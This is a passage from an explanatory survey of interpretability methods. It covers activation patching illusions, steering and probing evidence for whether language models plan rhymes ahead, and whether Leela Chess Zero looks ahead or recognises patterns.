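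The same numbers can produce false evidence of a plan. Suppose x is −1 when the first line of a couplet mentions a lamp and 1 when it doesn't, and the second line ends in "light" when the output is −1 and "night" when it is 1. The network stores h₁ in the first line and reads it only when it reaches the last word of the second. At the line break, h₂ holds an unused copy of x that attention put there, and h₃ is 0 in every couplet but affects the output in some other kind of text.

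The network has not chosen an ending at the line break, but two results could lead a researcher to mistake x for a plan there. A probe can read x from h₂ without error, and patching the line break along the mixed direction changes "light" to "night". Replacing the whole activation at the line break would expose the mistake, because h₃ would stay at 0 and the couplet would still end in "light".

### Name order in GPT-2

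Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object identification task. The model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a bottle of milk to someone, and should complete the sentence with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that three heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to copy the other name.

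Layer 8 also contains an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. It computes 3,072 numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to produce the 768 numbers it adds back. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the result, so many directions are disconnected. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

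Makelov and colleagues looked for the name-order signal using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction in the MLP's 3,072 numbers and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test sentences used names, objects, places and wording that did not appear in training. Each patch came from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order.

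They measured the model's preference between the names as the difference between the scores it gives them, and then how far a patch shifted that preference. A shift of 0% means no change, 100% means the preference disappears on average, and anything higher reverses it. They also counted how often the model switched to the other name.

| Patch | MLP: shift | MLP: switched | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: switched |
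|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP, the disconnected part is the component that W_out maps to zero. Every direction in the residual stream connects to some later part of the model, so in that case the researchers removed the component that cannot directly affect the three name-copying heads.

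The direction in the MLP fails both comparisons. Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, and removing the disconnected part took away most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream passes both, and it is close to the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive (cosine similarity 0.78). Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because all updates at a position go into that position's residual stream, so a signal there cannot bypass a patch as it can bypass an MLP.

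Two more checks support their reading. In one, they trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This shifted the preference even more than the direction in the trained MLP, so the effect seems to depend on where the MLP is in the network and very little on what it has learned. In the other, they used a 100-dimensional subspace in case a single direction could not capture the signal. The shift rose to 62%, then fell to 17% when they separated the disconnected parts.

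Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP computes its activations from that stream, so the activations will usually differ when the signal differs. W_out can also produce any output vector, so some direction in the activations will change the stream in the desired way. If information about a rhyme passes through the residual stream at a line break, a researcher could probably train a direction in an MLP there that changes the rhyme, even if the MLP doesn't help choose it.

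### Changing a fact where it is not stored

The factual-recall experiments used the larger GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP to change the model's answer, for example to make it say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of each direction. Replacing the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

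Makelov and colleagues also studied ROME, which rewrites a fact by making a small change to one MLP's W_out. Other researchers had found that such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part, every score fell below 0.001, on a scale where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. An edit can therefore create a path that the model did not use before. By the same reasoning, changing a rhyme by intervening at some layer doesn't show that the network stores the rhyme there.

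### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They are not the team that studied pre-caching, and several of them developed distributed alignment search. They mainly object that removing the disconnected part can make a true cause look like an illusion too.

In the toy network, a change is disconnected if it leaves h₁ + 2h₃ the same, such as raising h₁ by 2 and lowering h₃ by 1. Removing all such changes from the h₁ direction leaves (0.2, 0, 0.4). Putting that vector into the patching formula gives 20% of the original effect. Wu and colleagues calculate the same figure for an equivalent network with the numbers in a different order. By this standard, the h₁ direction would count as illusory even though it is the actual cause of the output.

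The same calculation gives 40% for the misleading direction (0, 1, 1)/√2, so the check would rank it above the true cause. But the formula expects a direction of length one, and both patches recover their full effect once the remaining vector is rescaled to that length. The remaining part of each direction points along (1, 0, 2), so the repeated patch changes h₁ itself. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make the true cause look even more illusory, which is wrong for this patch. Their broader objection still holds, because the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

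This problem is smaller in GPT-2. The name-order signal bypasses the MLP on its way to later layers, so a patch restricted to the MLP's activations can't accidentally change the original signal. The whole-activation comparison also gives separate evidence there.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP direction has a large enough effect to need explaining. Patching along it switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they routinely find much higher rates in their own studies, such as about 85% for a reasoning task in the model Alpaca. They add that the shift measure can exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%, even though the model behaves as before.

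That example is less worrying for these sentences, because GPT-2 typically starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A shift of 46.7% would reduce them to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the model usually gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that moves the preference halfway deserves attention.

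The objection to the factual-recall experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may only replace one answer with the other. The name-order experiment doesn't have this problem because it was tested on new sentences.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order search, they got a success rate of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and about 4% in the MLP. They conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order, so the two groups agree on where GPT-2 represents it. Their disagreement is partly about framing. Geiger is also listed as an author on the 2024 conference version of the paper that the reply criticises.

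The two groups still disagree about what a dormant path shows about a network. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. They think this is unlikely, because the cancellation would have to be nearly exact and because an MLP with random weights gives the same result.

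The mathematics alone does not determine which direction is the real cause. Makelov and colleagues show that their toy network can be described in rotated coordinates, where the misleading direction carries x to the output and the original h₁ is a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. Calling h₁ the real cause therefore assumes that h₁, h₂ and h₃ are meaningful units. Makelov and colleagues make a similar assumption about attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2, which is easier to defend because these components appear to have different functions.

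A planning claim is about what the network did when nobody intervened, so it doesn't depend on settling this question. A path that was dormant during the original run did not contribute to the couplet, and any two directions that cancelled out made no net contribution. In both cases the patch shows how someone could change the ending, which is weak evidence about how the network produced it.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

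Distributed alignment search rotates an activation, swaps some of the resulting numbers between two runs, and rotates it back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested replacing the rotation with any reversible function, which they call an alignment map. They found that if the map is flexible enough, the intervention itself can do the computation that the researcher hopes to find in the network.

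For example, the network in the staircase light example stores two switch positions, a and b, and compares them only when it writes the last word. An alignment map can convert (a, b) into (c, b), where c is 1 if the switches differ and 0 if they match. The map is reversible because a can be recovered from c and b. A researcher swaps c between two runs and then reverses the map, which sets a to the value that gives the new c when compared with b. When the network continues, its output therefore always matches the new c. The map made the comparison, but the result makes it look as if the network had already worked out whether the light was on.

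Sutter and colleagues prove that a map of this kind exists for any algorithm and any network that satisfy a few conditions. The network must solve the task and have enough units for the algorithm's steps. Each layer must also give different inputs different activations, and must be able to lead to every possible output. The theorem does not establish that anyone could learn the map from limited examples, so they tested this too.

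The experiments used Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the same kind of two-name sentence. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. With a nonlinear map, patches matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in models of every size with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after training. In a separate test, a small untrained network meant to compare pairs of inputs matched its proposed algorithm more than 80% of the time.

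This is the causal counterpart of a probe that learns the task itself. Linear maps were much less prone to it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the linear maps' success rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout training. Any trained intervention is therefore worth repeating on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP.

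Linear maps are only a partial safeguard. Suppose the staircase network later compares the switches by computing the absolute value of a − b. Patching the direction (1, −1)/√2 before this comparison gives a − b its value from the other run, so the patch always transfers the state of the light. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes had a higher success rate than the model's own accuracy, and suggest that these maps too may have learned part of the task.

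Testing on new material also helps. The nonlinear maps did poorly on test sentences that shared no names with the training sentences. As with probes, a planning study could split its data by rhyme, but this would not detect a map that learned a general rule, such as comparing two switches.

### Activations that never occur

The toy network normally produces only two activations, (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), and the misleading patch creates a third, (−1, 0, 1). Rejecting every patch that produces an abnormal activation would exclude this one, but it would also exclude a great many other interventions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for most shapes of the normal range, swapping individual coordinates must eventually create activations outside it. Suppose that normal activations fill a circle of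 radius r. If a patch takes its first coordinate from (r, 0) and its second from (0, r), the result is (r, r), which lies outside the circle.

They also measured three common methods: moving activations along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with reconstructions built from features, and a version of distributed alignment search. All three produced sets of activations that differed from normal sets by more than two normal sets differ from each other.

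Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it does not affect later computations, and pernicious if it activates a hidden path or changes behaviour in a way the experiment does not measure. Which label applies depends partly on the claim being made. A departure that W_out cancels is harmless to a claim about the MLP's output, but could mislead someone studying the individual terms that add up to that output.

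How far a patch moves the activations from normal does not show whether the patch is misleading. In the toy network, patching h₁ correctly identifies the cause, but it produces (1, −1, 0), which is 1.41 units from the line through the two normal activations. The misleading patch produces an activation only 1.22 units from that line, so a researcher who chose the patch closer to normal would choose the misleading one.

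Even so, keeping activations closer to normal should reduce the chance of activating a dormant path. Grant and colleagues did this in a language model with 7 billion parameters by adding a penalty for abnormal activations while training the alignment. The activations stayed closer to normal, and the patches succeeded as often as before. They present the method as a first step because it reduces all departures from normal without identifying the harmful ones.

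None of these studies re-tests a published planning claim, and some planning experiments are less exposed to the problem than others. Ma and Rui replaced whole activations, so they did not train a direction that could combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. Maar and colleagues steered with the difference vector between two rhyme families. If activations are constant along some direction across both families, that direction contributes nothing to the vector, so adding the vector cannot change activations along a strictly dormant direction at that layer. A large enough vector can still push activations beyond their normal range.

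Interventions on features are harder to judge. Grant and colleagues mention that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15. Grant and colleagues think this may have moved the activations far from normal, but they did not measure the effect.

### Removing a direction without removing the information

Researchers can also make the opposite error of deleting a direction, seeing no change in the output, and concluding that the network did not need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this does not follow. The usual test trains a probe, deletes the direction it uses, and measures how much worse the network performs. Jiang also trained a new probe on the altered activations.

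In a transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the new probe matched the original's accuracy of 1.000. In a Mamba network that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of 1s, accuracy was 0.987 with the original probe and 0.988 with the new one. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run. The deletion had disabled one way of reading the information without removing it from the network.

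The first two numbers of the toy activation, (x, x, 0), are enough to show both possible mistakes, and Jiang uses an equivalent example. Deleting h₂ leaves the output unchanged, which might suggest that the network does not need x. Deleting h₁ reduces the output to 0, which might suggest that the activation no longer contains x. In both cases, a new probe can read x from the remaining copy.

Jiang therefore deleted a whole subspace, using the method Elazar and colleagues had applied to BERT. In two pretrained models, this lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 0.03. Deleting a subspace instead of a single direction could completely change the conclusion. In a pretrained Mamba model on the odd-or-even task, deleting the probe's single direction had lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole subspace removed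 almost all of it. The single direction had been a poor choice because the activations varied along it no more than along a random direction.

Some of these directions could hold information in a nonlinear form that survives the procedure, as Jiang acknowledges. The experiments also used small models and tasks with exact answers, so the numbers may not carry over to large language models writing verse. But the extra probe is easy to run, and it would help researchers interpret planning experiments that delete features. If a researcher deletes the features for "night" at a line break and the model still writes "night", a new probe can test whether the word can still be decoded there. If it can, the result is weak evidence either way about whether the model planned the word.

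Deleting more directions until no probe can predict the ending "night" will probably also delete the sound of "fright", because that sound predicts "night" too. If the model then stops rhyming, it may have lost a plan for "night", or only the sound it needed to find a rhyme later.

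## Steering that changes the words without changing a plan

Steering can produce false evidence of planning. If a researcher steers a model towards "night" and the couplet then ends in "night", the steering may have given the model a new plan. But it could also have raised the word's probability directly, changed the subject of the text, or damaged the model so badly that it repeated the word.

A transformer scores each word by comparing its final activation with an output vector for that word. Adding a vector v to the final activation raises the score of a word with output vector u by roughly v·u, which multiplies the word's odds by e^(v·u). Suppose "night" has a probability of 0.2% at every step of an eight-word line. Raising its score by 4 at every step multiplies its odds by about 55 and raises its probability to nearly 10%. The chance that it appears somewhere in the line rises from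 1.6% to about 56%, although nothing in the network represents how the line will end. Steering at only one early position limits this effect, but attention may carry the added vector to later positions, where it can also raise the word's score.

A change of topic is harder to detect. Steering with a vector for "rabbit" may lead a model to write about fields and hopping, and those words then make "rabbit" more likely as the last word. The topic could explain every word in the line, even though the line seems to build towards its ending.

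Damage is obvious to anyone who reads the outputs, but a program that only counts how many contain "rabbit" will record it as success.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues have the strongest positive result, because their intervention changed both the rhyming word and the words before it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They used an auxiliary network of 30 million features to trace what had contributed to "rabbit". At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which then influenced the last word.

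Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lowering only the score of "rabbit" would have changed just the last word. A change of topic is also a poor explanation for the loss of "like", which is not a word about rabbits. A better explanation, suggested by the trace, is that the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

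They also tested the intervention at different positions in this couplet, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" at one token at a time. Only the intervention at the line break affected the last word. If adding "green" anywhere were enough to promote the word, other positions should have worked too.

A wider test is less conclusive about whether the earlier words prepare for the ending. When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the earlier words led up to it. One line about books became "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit", in which "hop and bounce" might come from the subject alone. A line about a bot became "who tried to be helpful and green", where the earlier words do little to set up "green".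 Another "rabbit" injection produced "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their auxiliary network lacked the right features or the model does not always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. The auxiliary network only approximates the model. Their interventions also hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. For this reason, the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's output.

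### New lines that do not lead to the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested the earlier words more directly, on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each of the five models completed them. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

Researchers looked for features that represented a sound, such as a vowel or a final consonant, at the end of each couplet's first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a different rhyme, taken from another couplet, by 7. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. Since the models often fail to rhyme even without steering, this is fairly strong evidence that they plan ahead, at least for a sound.

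The middle of the line changed as well. The researchers measured how many opening tokens the steered line shared with the original. They compared this with the overlap between the original and a line the model wrote by sampling its words at random instead of always taking the most probable one. Steering changed the line more than random sampling did in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest models.

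Those changes could still be unrelated to the rhyme. For example, steering towards "fear" might change "and hoped that dawn would end the night" to "and hoped that someone would appear". Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both versions of each line and had the models supply it again while steering towards the new rhyme. If the models had written the new line to reach that rhyme, they should find it more often after "someone would" than after "dawn would end the", but they found it about equally often after both. The new line also did little to prevent the original rhyme, which the models still produced about 60% of the time when completing the new line without steering.

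A model can therefore write different words before a different rhyme without using those words to reach it. The test may miss weak backward planning because steering stays on while the model chooses the last word, and may force the rhyme from almost any context. The researchers' rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them. They report that the results for the larger models lean slightly towards backward planning, and conclude only that strong backward planning is absent.

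### Controls on "a" and "an"

The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test in one respect, because neither article is tied to a topic. Steering a model towards accountancy might make it write about ledgers, but that change of topic alone should not make "an" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen used descriptions of 458 professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". They put a completed example before each description so that the model would answer with an article and a noun.

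They defined a planning feature as one active at the last word of the prompt, "is", and linked to the expected noun. A feature counted as linked if it raised the score of the noun or its first token, or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. Setting these features to zero hurt performance on "an", and multiplying them by five where the model had been wrong made "an" much more likely.

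The random-feature control tests whether changing other features in the same way would have the same effect. For each prompt, the researchers chose an equal number of random features that were active at "is" and applied the same changes. Setting them to zero sometimes hurt performance, but multiplying them by five did not improve it. The amplification result is more informative, since damage alone is unlikely to make a model better at grammar. However, the control matches the number of features but not the size of the resulting change, so some of the random disturbances may have been smaller.

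A second control tests whether a planning feature promotes the article directly. The "accountant" feature adds a vector to the residual stream. If that vector happened to resemble the output vector for "an", the feature would raise the score of "an" even if no later computation connected the noun to its article. Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features again but held every other feature at its original value. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the planning features by five now hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as the ones that promote "an". This means the model had computed the article from the noun, as backward planning requires.

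The same control gave a mixed result in Chinese, where a measure word comes before its noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features for one noun with those for another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. With the other features held fixed, the effect was about half as large. The researchers suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that a noun's features can promote them directly. The share of the steering effect explained by direct promotion may therefore differ greatly between tasks.

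Steering with planning features can also make a model write a noun without preparing for it. When Hanna and Ameisen used features from the "a" and "an" task to steer models writing children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but much less often put an article before it.

### Repetition and derailed code

The two researchers also steered short fragments of stories with the features for upcoming words, such as "night", that they had found in a minority of couplets. They applied these features at three to seven times the normal strength, then checked whether the output contained the word, whether it was coherent up to that word, and whether the words just before it had changed to suit it. Some outputs passed all three checks, as when "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". Others were incoherent, such as "a day when all the day of day day day". Even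 in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of outputs passed all three checks, though far more contained the word.

Nainani and colleagues don't classify cases where steering damages the output. For example, suppressing features in a coding task made Gemma-2-2B write line after line of quotation marks. They also don't classify cases where the later word already appears in the prompt, because the feature may represent that earlier occurrence.

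Otherwise they look for features that promote a later token, meaning that the token is among the ten or so whose scores the feature raises most. A planning feature must also pass the suppression test described earlier. They call it improvisation if a feature affects the later token only at the step just before that token.

By these criteria, Gemma-2-2B improvised on the carrot couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last step. Of 60 programming problems the model solved, the researchers classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation.

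In one planning case, the model was sorting pairs by their second element and had written "sorted(marks". It then wrote a comma and an instruction that used the index 1. Suppressing features for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma. Nainani and colleagues infer that it wrote the comma because it intended to write "1". But closing the bracket ends the function call, so "1" can appear only if the bracket stays open. Suppressing a feature that only encouraged the model to continue inside the brackets would have the same effect, and that feature's link to "1" could be a coincidence. The researchers acknowledge that in some cases only one of a feature's ten top words matched a later token and the others were unrelated to the task.

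In another case, Gemma-2-2B wrote a formula for tetrahedral numbers containing the factor n + 2, and the researchers trace its plan for the "2" back to a feature at the word "find" near the beginning of the prompt. This looks wrong, because the prompt up to that point contained only a general introduction and the words "Write a function to find". Gemma-2-2B's activations cannot depend on later tokens, so the activation at "find" could not reflect which function the prompt went on to specify. Suppressing the feature did change the program, but the feature cannot have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing the same number of random features at the same position would show how often such changes happen by accident.

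### Steering 23 models by rhyme

Maar and colleagues reach the broadest conclusion, that planning is universal in language models with at least a billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. For each of 20 pairs of rhyme families, they computed a steering vector from 85 first lines per family and tested it on 20 others, with 50 samples per line. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

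This held in every family only when they steered at the last word of the first line, usually in early layers. As with Ma and Rui's patch at layer 1, such an intervention may amount to changing the word the model has read. A model that improvised would also switch rhymes, because it would attend to the altered word when it reached the end of the second line. Forward planning in this sense is therefore compatible with choosing the rhyme at the last moment.

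The evidence for backward planning comes from a regeneration test. The researchers took second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. With no first line to rhyme with, the model should choose an "-ick" word more often than chance only if the remaining words favour that rhyme. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the other rhyme families appeared. Lines written under steering favoured the rhyme they were steered toward about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured their own.

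A model that improvises could also pass this test, because it may end a line wherever a rhyme fits. Suppose it ends each line as soon as it writes a rhyming word, and the chance that the next word rhymes is 50% at one point in ten and 2% everywhere else. The average chance is 6.8%, but about 74% of lines will end at one of the 50% points. If a researcher removes the last word of every line, the model will rhyme again in about 37% of cases, although it never planned to. The metre of a couplet leaves few places to stop, so the real effect should be smaller. Cutting every line after the same number of words and letting the model finish it would avoid the problem.

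Changes early in the line are harder to explain this way. In one example from Gemma3 27B, steering from an "-ee" rhyme to "-ight" changed the most probable next word right after the line's opening "Now". But the Qwen3 couplets show that an early change doesn't necessarily help the model reach the rhyme. The vector could also encode a topic as well as a rhyme, because many common "-ight" words are about light and darkness.

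In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering towards a single word was much weaker and less reliable than steering towards a rhyme sound. Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "night" rather than "light", or the reverse, after a first line ending in "tight". The steering vector changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in the 9B model and 50 in the 27B model. They suggest that plans for specific words may appear only in larger models.

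A small experiment by Maar and colleagues includes a useful control for influence through the written text. Gemma3 27B answered questions such as how many keys remain when 4 of 7 are lost, beginning its answer with "Now there". The researchers steered the model between the answers 1 and 3 at the question mark. When the correct answer was 1, steering towards 3 changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of outputs but never changed the number to 3.

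In the opposite direction, the verb changed in 9.4% of outputs and the number in 9.0%. For the question about the keys, the figures were 93% and 58%. If that question was one of the ten test questions, it alone accounts for almost all of the changed verbs. The researchers also added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The changed verb alone therefore does not explain the changed number, at least where steering worked. This control is even more important for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, because Hanna and Ameisen found that these models often write "1" after an incorrect "is".

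### Scale, architecture or method

The four studies differ in their models, their interventions and what they count as evidence that a line leads to its rhyme.

| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Evidence about the earlier words | Backward planning in couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Word features at the line break | The line is rewritten to suit the new word | Yes, in selected cases |
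| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Sound features at the end of the first line | The new line makes the new rhyme easier to reach | Little |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for a later word | The next token and one on the way change | None in the carrot couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Average difference between rhyme families | The line alone favours the rhyme | Yes, in every model |

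Two of the teams, Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on couplets and reached different conclusions about backward planning, so differences in method must explain part of the disagreement. The regeneration test can detect a slight tendency in the words of a line, since no first line or steering forces the rhyme. But a convenient stopping point can look like preparation in this test. Running both tests on the same set of Qwen3 couplets would show how much of the disagreement remains.

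The choice of features can also affect the result. Nainani and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B using 16,384 features per layer that others had trained on the base version. Hanna and Ameisen had ten times as many per layer. A plan that no feature represents would look like improvisation, so the contrast between Claude and Gemma on the carrot couplet could come from the models or from the features used to study them.

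The effect of scale is clearer within one model family and one task. The two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", while Qwen3-14B chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, and accuracy rose steadily with size between them. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had many active planning features when they chose "an" correctly and far fewer when they did not. Boosting those features improved the two models' performance, so they seem to have part of the mechanism but do not activate it reliably.

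Steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B but not in the larger Qwen3-32B, so scale alone cannot explain where it works. Gemma models also have a larger vocabulary and represent about 70% of the test rhymes as single tokens, compared with 51% for Qwen3 and Llama 3. This does not explain the difference, because the results barely changed when Maar and colleagues repeated their main measurements using only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model. Some other difference in architecture or training data must be responsible, but comparing finished models cannot show which.

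Training after the initial next-token stage may also matter. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on the rhyming measures. On Nainani and colleagues' programming problems, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. The base model often had planning features too, sometimes for the wrong token. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign, and it wrote the correct formula once the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features.

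## Look-ahead or recognised patterns in chess and Sokoban

The couplet studies conflict on whether the words of a line lead up to its rhyme, which is hard to settle because so many different words could come before "night". In board games, it is easier to tell whether an early move prepares a later one, because the rules determine what each move makes possible. The game-playing networks that researchers have studied also choose each move without writing any text first, so if a representation of a later move affects the present one, it must do so inside the network.

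Even so, such a representation does not show that the network looked ahead. In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. One player might find the knight move by looking ahead, imagining the rook on h4 and seeing that the king cannot escape. Another might recognise the usual features from many similar sacrifices, including a rook that can reach h4. The second player is using a multi-move pattern, an arrangement of pieces on the current board that indicates a certain sequence of moves will work.

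Both players need to know about h4, so if two networks chose the knight move in these two ways, a probe could probably predict the rook move from either one, and changing the activations at h4 could stop either network from choosing the knight move. The difference should show in unfamiliar positions, because look-ahead applies the same steps to any arrangement of pieces, while a network that relies on patterns has to learn each pattern from examples. A network could also combine the two, using a pattern to suggest a move and a short calculation to check it.

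### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program in which a neural network guides a search through possible lines of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues argued that the network looks ahead even without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and one pass through it gives a probability for every legal move. It treats the 64 squares of the board like the tokens of a text, so researchers can patch the activation at a square such as h4 just as they would patch the activation at a token such as a line break.

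Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50% probability and a much smaller chess network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

Filtering with the small network partly substitutes for a text-only baseline, because it removes puzzles that a simple predictor could solve from the board. But it rules out only simple patterns. A network with almost 300 times as many parameters can store many more patterns, including subtler ones, so it could solve the remaining puzzles without looking ahead.

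The researchers used the small network again to design their patches. For each puzzle they added, removed or moved one piece so that Leela rated the winning move as bad, while the small network's rating of it hardly changed. They then copied Leela's activations on the altered board into its run on the original, one square at a time, and measured the change in the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) that Leela gave the correct move.

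The most informative square was the one where the player's follow-up move would land, such as h4 in the example. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers excluded this square, the altered square and the landing square of the player's first move, then took the largest effect among the remaining 61 or so squares in each puzzle. That effect averaged 0.55.

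The twelfth attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the follow-up square to the square where the first move lands. Zeroing this single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so Leela must often get the information in other ways or do without it.

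Another experiment comes closer to separating calculation from recognised patterns. Leela has 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. For example, if the follow-up was a rook move to h4, the researchers blocked the information that the rook heads carry away from h4, except to the rook's current square. Leela could still consider the move, but the block should have made it harder to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking the same heads at a random square, had little effect.

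No rook is on h4 when Leela makes this computation, so it seems to apply what it has learned about rook moves in general to a rook that is not there yet, which is a step of look-ahead. Recognising a multi-move pattern might include the same check, since it requires establishing that a rook on h4 would attack the king, but recognising the pattern would then involve calculation too.

A probe also predicted the landing square of the follow-up move with 92% accuracy after layer 12, given the landing square of the first move. The same probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, but this baseline can't separate look-ahead from recognised patterns. Probing the small network would have been useful, because it knows some chess but cannot solve the puzzles.

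Jenner and colleagues limit their claim to unusually complex positions and a single line of play. They did not test whether Leela compares several lines, and they do not explain precisely how it looks ahead.

### A test on composed problems

One critic of the study argued that multi-move patterns explain all of its results, and tested Leela on composed chess problems. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in games, so a network that relies on familiar patterns should struggle. The critic began with 193,704 problems from a German association for chess composition. Removing those with invented rules or faulty solutions left 54,424, of which 1,895 had only one winning move. About two-thirds of these were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

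Leela chose the correct first move in just over half of the problems, and did so more often when the mate was longer. If it had been calculating the mates, longer ones should have been harder, as they are for people and for programs that search.

The network's second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A player who has seen a forced mate should be confident of winning, but Leela's estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% for the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to almost zero, even for problems Leela had solved.

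The result about mate length is weak evidence against look-ahead. The critic suggests that composers of short problems choose more surprising first moves because they have fewer later moves to be inventive with. If so, short mates are hard to guess for a reason unrelated to calculation, which could hide any extra difficulty of long mates.

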